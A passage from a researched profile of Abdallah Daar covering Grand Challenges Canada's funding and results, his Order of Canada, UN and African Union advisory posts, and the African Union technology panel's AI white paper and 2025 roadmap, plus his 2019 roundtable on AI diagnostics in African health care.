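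A panel of outside experts was more favourable in Grand Challenges Canada's *Report of the International Expert Panel review of GCC* (2015), and singled out the work on mental health and on mothers and children for praise. Neither review settles the argument about technology. Canada's Treasury Board defines value for money as relevance and performance, so a programme can be judged good value for money without evidence that spending the same sum on vaccination or clinics would have saved fewer lives.

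### Results and funding in 2026

The official totals are now much larger. Global Affairs Canada's *Secretary of State Sarai announces renewed investment in Grand Challenges Canada* (2026) credits the organisation with 1,600 innovations in 109 countries, 125,000 lives saved and more than 100 million people reached. "Reached" is a loose measure, since a year earlier Grand Challenges Canada counted 85 million people reached but only 28 million whose lives had improved.

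Grand Challenges Canada reviewed the projects it had helped to expand and found that more than a third were sustaining or increasing their impact years after the funding ended, so a majority may not have been. Projects with strong local leaders lasted better, and those that worked through public services had better long-term adoption. The organisation has since worked with officials in Kenya and Ethiopia to match projects to what their health ministries want, which partly meets what the critics asked for in 2011.

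In March 2026 the government renewed its support with $200 million over five years, less than it pledged for the first five years even before adjusting for inflation. The new funding averages $40 million a year, compared with about $48 million from the government in 2024–25, when the organisation's total revenue was $70 million.

Sarai (2026), in *Remarks by Secretary of State (International Development) Randeep Sarai to announce funding*, said that each government dollar over the past five years had brought in another $2.66 from partners and donors. Most of that money probably goes straight to the projects, since other funders provided only 32% of Grand Challenges Canada's own revenue in 2024–25. Some partners and donors might have invested without the government money.

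### The Order of Canada

Canada appointed Daar an Officer of the Order of Canada on 11 May 2017, and he received the insignia a year later. The citation, published in Governor General of Canada's *Dr. Abdallah S. Daar*, recognizes a career devoted to "improving public health worldwide". It calls him "a co-creator of Grand Challenges Canada" and says he helped create the Global Alliance for Chronic Diseases. It lists surgery among his academic fields but does not mention his transplant operations.

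## The African Union technology panel and its work on AI

### Earlier advisory posts

Daar had advised the African Union on technology before 2016. The Dalla Lana School of Public Health and the Islamic World Academy of Sciences list him as a former member of the African Union's High Level Panel on Modern Biotechnology, a subject related to his Toronto research on genomics in poorer countries.

In October 2013, STIAS (2013) announced that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had invited Daar to join a new Scientific Advisory Board. The board had 26 members, according to Genome Canada, a research funder where Daar had been a board member since 2012. Its members advised Ban and the heads of UN agencies on how science could support sustainable development.

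Ban asked the members what scientific concerns they had about the future of people and the planet. They answered with a Delphi study, the method Daar had used for chronic disease, though there is no evidence that he chose it here. Each member proposed "a big idea" for meeting the UN's development goals over the next 15 years, and the board ranked the proposals. IISD (2015), an institute that reports on UN meetings, named eight of the priorities, none of them about AI. They include managing the oceans sustainably, a global strategy against infectious agents and universal access to safe drinking water.

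The board delivered its final report in September 2016. AIP's *UN Report Promotes Science as Key to Sustainable Development and Sound Decision-Making* reprints the board's ten recommendations, including one that developing countries should spend at least 1% of national income on research and richer countries at least 3%. The recommendation closest to AI concerns the "burgeoning flow of scientific data", which the board thought could do great good if managed well. TWAS's *UN board* lists Daar as a member but does not say what each member contributed.

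Ban's successor, António Guterres, later set up a board with the same name, as UNU's *UN Secretary-General Creates Scientific Advisory Board* reports. The new UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on AI deception in March 2026, more than nine years after Daar's board ended, so it should not count as his work.

### How APET came about and how it works

In January 2016 the African Union's heads of state told its development agency, then called the NEPAD Agency, to set up a system for getting expert advice on technology. This became the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET). NEPAD Agency (2016) announced on 18 December that Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, who chaired the African Union Commission, had appointed ten experts to the panel. STIAS (2016) had already mentioned Daar's appointment on 1 December.

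The panel advises the African Union and its member states on which new technologies matter for Africa, and how to get the most from them while limiting the harm they may do. It also suggests ways for neighbouring countries to align their rules. The terms of reference published by AUDA-NEPAD include the possible consequences of *not* adopting a technology. In its announcement, the NEPAD Agency likewise called for regulation "without imposing an undue burden on adoption". The panel was therefore meant to support adoption as well as safety, and its later advice on AI has the same leaning.

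In the news report *Panel formed to advise Africa on use of technologies*, the agency's Aggrey Ambali said the panel had "no predetermined priority area". Calestous Juma, a Harvard professor of international development and one of the panel's first leaders, said the mobile phone had inspired it. Technologies had routinely reached Africa when nearly obsolete elsewhere, but the mobile phone had broken that pattern.

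Staff from AUDA-NEPAD and the African Union Commission serve as the panel's secretariat. They research, write and edit its reports, with contributions from outside experts. The panel's members discuss the work at formal meetings and decide whether to endorse it, and AUDA-NEPAD attributes the conclusions and recommendations to the members. The head of the Commission receives the finished report and passes it to the summit of African leaders. A single government can also ask the panel for advice if the question affects regional cooperation.

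A member named in an APET report belonged to the group responsible for its conclusions, but he may not have written any of it and might have worded a particular recommendation differently.

### Member, not co-chair

The December 2016 announcement names two co-chairs, Juma and Yaye Kène Gassama, a professor at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar and a former research minister of Senegal. Daar is one of the other eight members, several of whom ran scientific academies or research institutes. Another is Berhanu Abegaz, then head of the African Academy of Sciences. He and Daar had launched a series of summer schools for young African scientists at STIAS that June.

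Juma died in December 2017. By June 2018, when the panel launched its first reports, Gassama was its sole chair, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Reports on Emerging Technologies Focused on Malaria Control & Elimination*. AUDA-NEPAD's *African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies Appoints Two New Members* (2022) still identified her as chair and announced replacements for two members who had died. One of the new members, the Ugandan biomedical engineer William Wasswa, leads a university laboratory for medical imaging and AI.

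The panel's AI white paper, dated June 2023, its AI roadmap of February 2025 and its undated web page all list Gassama as chair and Daar as a member. A KFSHRC profile written after October 2018 also calls Daar a member, and the panel's white paper on COVID-19, the African Academy of Sciences' *Harnessing innovation and emerging technologies*, lists him among the "other members". No source appears to call him co-chair, and none shows a change of leadership since February 2025.

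### Ten technologies and three reports

APET began with a survey of which emerging technologies might matter most to African economies, then chose ten: gene drives, microgrids, drones for precision agriculture, "next-generation medicine", AI, urban agriculture, synthetic biology (chiefly gene editing), 3D printing, next-generation batteries and water purification. The entries vary widely in breadth, from microgrids, which are a particular kind of electricity network, to next-generation medicine, which could cover almost any new medical technology.

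The panel started with three of the more specific ones. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, gives the titles of the reports:

- *Gene Drives for Malaria Control and Elimination in Africa*. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Scientists hope to use one to make malaria mosquitoes rarer or unable to carry the parasite.
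- *Drones on the Horizon*, on how small unmanned aircraft could help farmers to raise their output.
- *Micro-grids*, on local electricity networks that can run independently of the national grid, which makes them useful where the grid is unreliable or absent.

Gene drives are the hardest of the three to govern, because mosquitoes cross borders and a release in one country could affect its neighbours. They illustrate why the African Union wanted common rules. The panel called for working regulatory systems at national and regional levels.

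African leaders endorsed the recommendations at their summit in January 2018, and the panel launched the reports in Kigali on 8 June. It is much less clear what governments did with them. AUDA-NEPAD's account of the panel's achievements lists the reports, the endorsement and a series of training dialogues for senior officials, but no law that a country passed on the panel's advice. At a meeting in April 2022, the panel followed up on malaria by backing a plan to extend a West African mosquito-control platform to the whole continent and approving the method for a supplementary report on gene drives. It also looked for ways to fund its secretariat for the next 10 to 20 years, and Gassama said more people needed to know about its work.

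### The white paper on AI

AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024) is the panel's first major document on AI. The text is dated June 2023, but the cover of the circulated version is dated April 2024, so the panel had probably finished most of it well before its release. It lists three groups of authors: the panel, the secretariat and 27 "AI experts and researchers". Six of the 27 also belong to another group, Wasswa to the panel and the other five to the secretariat. Most of the technical knowledge of AI probably came from the outside researchers, who included Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Kathleen Siminyu, then at the Mozilla Foundation.

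The white paper is mainly about economic development. It presents AI as a way to raise productivity and improve health care, farming and schooling. It concedes that the infrastructure is expensive but argues that doing without it would cost Africa more in the long run.

The panel wants each country to have a national AI strategy, strong data protection laws and some means of auditing AI systems and explaining their decisions. It also recommends tax cuts and simpler paperwork to help small firms use AI. It suggests making more data available through open platforms and data marketplaces, and building up demand for data centres on the continent. It calls for schools and universities to teach AI at every level, and for AI training for workers in the main regional languages. It also proposes a new African AI research institute that would work across several countries and deal with privacy and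 fairness as well as the technology.

The white paper also proposes an African Union AI Fund of US$100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research. That is very little for 55 countries. France, which the panel holds up as an example, invested €1.5 billion in AI.

The passage that sets out the paper's purpose, including its "regulatory and investment-oriented approach", follows the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI almost word for word. The aims may suit Africa just as well, but the borrowed wording is poor evidence of what any individual panel member thinks.

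### The roadmap of February 2025

AUDA-NEPAD's AI roadmap turns these ideas into a programme for 2025 to 2030 and is more specific about regulation. Governments would classify uses of AI as high, medium or low risk and supervise them accordingly. A national AI council would oversee the policy. Developers would have to meet certification standards before deploying a system. Start-ups could first test their products in a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled trial under a regulator's supervision. Countries would also amend their existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and intellectual property.

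Sorting by risk makes sense for governments with few specialists, because they can concentrate on the systems most likely to hurt people. But officials need to be able to tell which class a system belongs in, and the roadmap's chapter on regulation does not define high risk or say what developers of high-risk systems must do. It also encourages industries to write some of their own rules. That would save governments work, though they would still need people who could check that companies followed the rules. According to AUDA-NEPAD, most African countries do not yet have a dedicated AI policy.

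The roadmap calls for high-performance computing centres, national datasets and data centres in Africa, so that countries depend less on foreign companies. The data centres would run on renewable energy, partly because power cuts are frequent in most of the continent. AUDA-NEPAD also wants data to move more easily between African countries under the continent's free trade agreement. These aims could conflict if governments insist on keeping their citizens' data at home, and countries would have to agree on which data may cross borders.

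The skills proposals cover primary school through university and include apprenticeships, courses for informal workers and programmes for women and girls. AUDA-NEPAD also hopes to draw on African researchers abroad, using research grants and centres of excellence to attract them.

The roadmap uses "risk" in two senses. In the section on regulation, risks are harms that AI might cause, such as bias, misuse of data and algorithmic discrimination. In the section on monitoring, the risks to be tracked include gaps in the law, too little computing power, a shortage of specialists and weak enforcement of ethical rules. Apart from the last, these are mostly reasons why Africa might fail to adopt AI, and a country could improve on all of them without making its AI systems any safer.

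The proposed investment fund has doubled to $200 million. AUDA-NEPAD also plans an advisory council on AI governance and a dashboard to follow each country's progress. Under the timetable, countries would set up regulators and pilot projects by 2027 and expand AI across the main sectors of their economies by 2030.

### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union Commission prepared the Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union adopted in July 2024. It is separate from the white paper and the roadmap, although both are called a "Continental Strategy" in their opening pages. The adopted strategy sets the overall policy, and AUDA-NEPAD describes its roadmap as a "complementary resource" that adds practical steps, a timetable and ways of raising money. Daar's membership of APET links him to the white paper and the roadmap, but does not make him an author of the Commission's strategy.

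The panel has also dealt with AI in medicine, which is closer to Daar's field. At a meeting in Lilongwe, Malawi, in September 2024, it reviewed and endorsed a monograph on new health technologies, including AI and internet-connected medical devices. AFIDEP (2024), the African research institute that co-hosted the meeting and helped prepare the monograph, does not report who attended or what individual members said.

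### Daar's own work on AI

Daar showed his personal interest in AI most clearly when he and Bernard Lategan organised a meeting at STIAS on 12–14 November 2019. STIAS's *Looking at the power of digitisation to improve health* (2019) describes it as a roundtable on whether AI-based diagnostic tools could give more people in Africa access to health care. The participants included officials, academics, insurers and private health companies.

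They discussed two services already in use. Ada Health is an app that asks users questions and gives them general health information. MomConnect sends information to pregnant women in South Africa and had 2.8 million users at the time. The main argument for such tools was the pressure on public clinics. About three-quarters of the 6.5 million people in South Africa's Western Cape depend on public health care, and they account for 17 million visits or other contacts a year, roughly three and a half each.

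The group also saw obstacles. Health workers had little training in digital systems, some resisted relying on them, and provinces needed to share patient data better. Participants wanted clinical protocols, quality checks and more thought about the ethics of having AI rather than a human make a diagnosis. STIAS reports this as the group's discussion and does not quote Daar, so his own answer to the ethical question is unknown. The meeting does show that, three years into his time on APET and well before the panel's white paper, he thought AI diagnosis deserved serious attention.

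STIAS used the roundtable to decide whether to take up AI diagnostics as a long-term project under its Health in Transition theme, which Daar convened. Its programme committee approved further work, and a second meeting was due on 15 and 16 April 2020. According to STIAS's *Exploratory consultation on the potential of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Diagnostics*, participants would have reviewed a survey of existing African projects, identified the remaining obstacles to using the tools, and looked for money for fellowships. STIAS postponed the meeting "until further notice", presumably because of the pandemic. STIAS's list of Daar's events shows no later meeting on AI, so the project seems to have stopped there.

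His later talks at STIAS were on other subjects, and STIAS's reports of them do not mention AI. In *Need for African collaboration for pandemic studies* (2022), he proposed a network of scientists to study pandemics in Africa and argued that "It's time for Africans to set our own priorities". The roadmap similarly calls for African control over AI, but Daar was talking about health research. *Everything is connected, linked and related to everything else* (2023) reports a seminar in which he linked pandemics to heart disease and diabetes. In both talks he complained about disinformation and the unequal supply of vaccines.

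Much of his published work from these years is about how conditions in the womb and early childhood affect health later in life. The closest to a signed article on an emerging technology is "Nanotechnology, equity and global health", which he wrote with Fabio Salamanca-Buentello for *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2021. Daar does not appear to have published an article or given a talk on AI under his own name, and he has made no known personal statement on AI safety.
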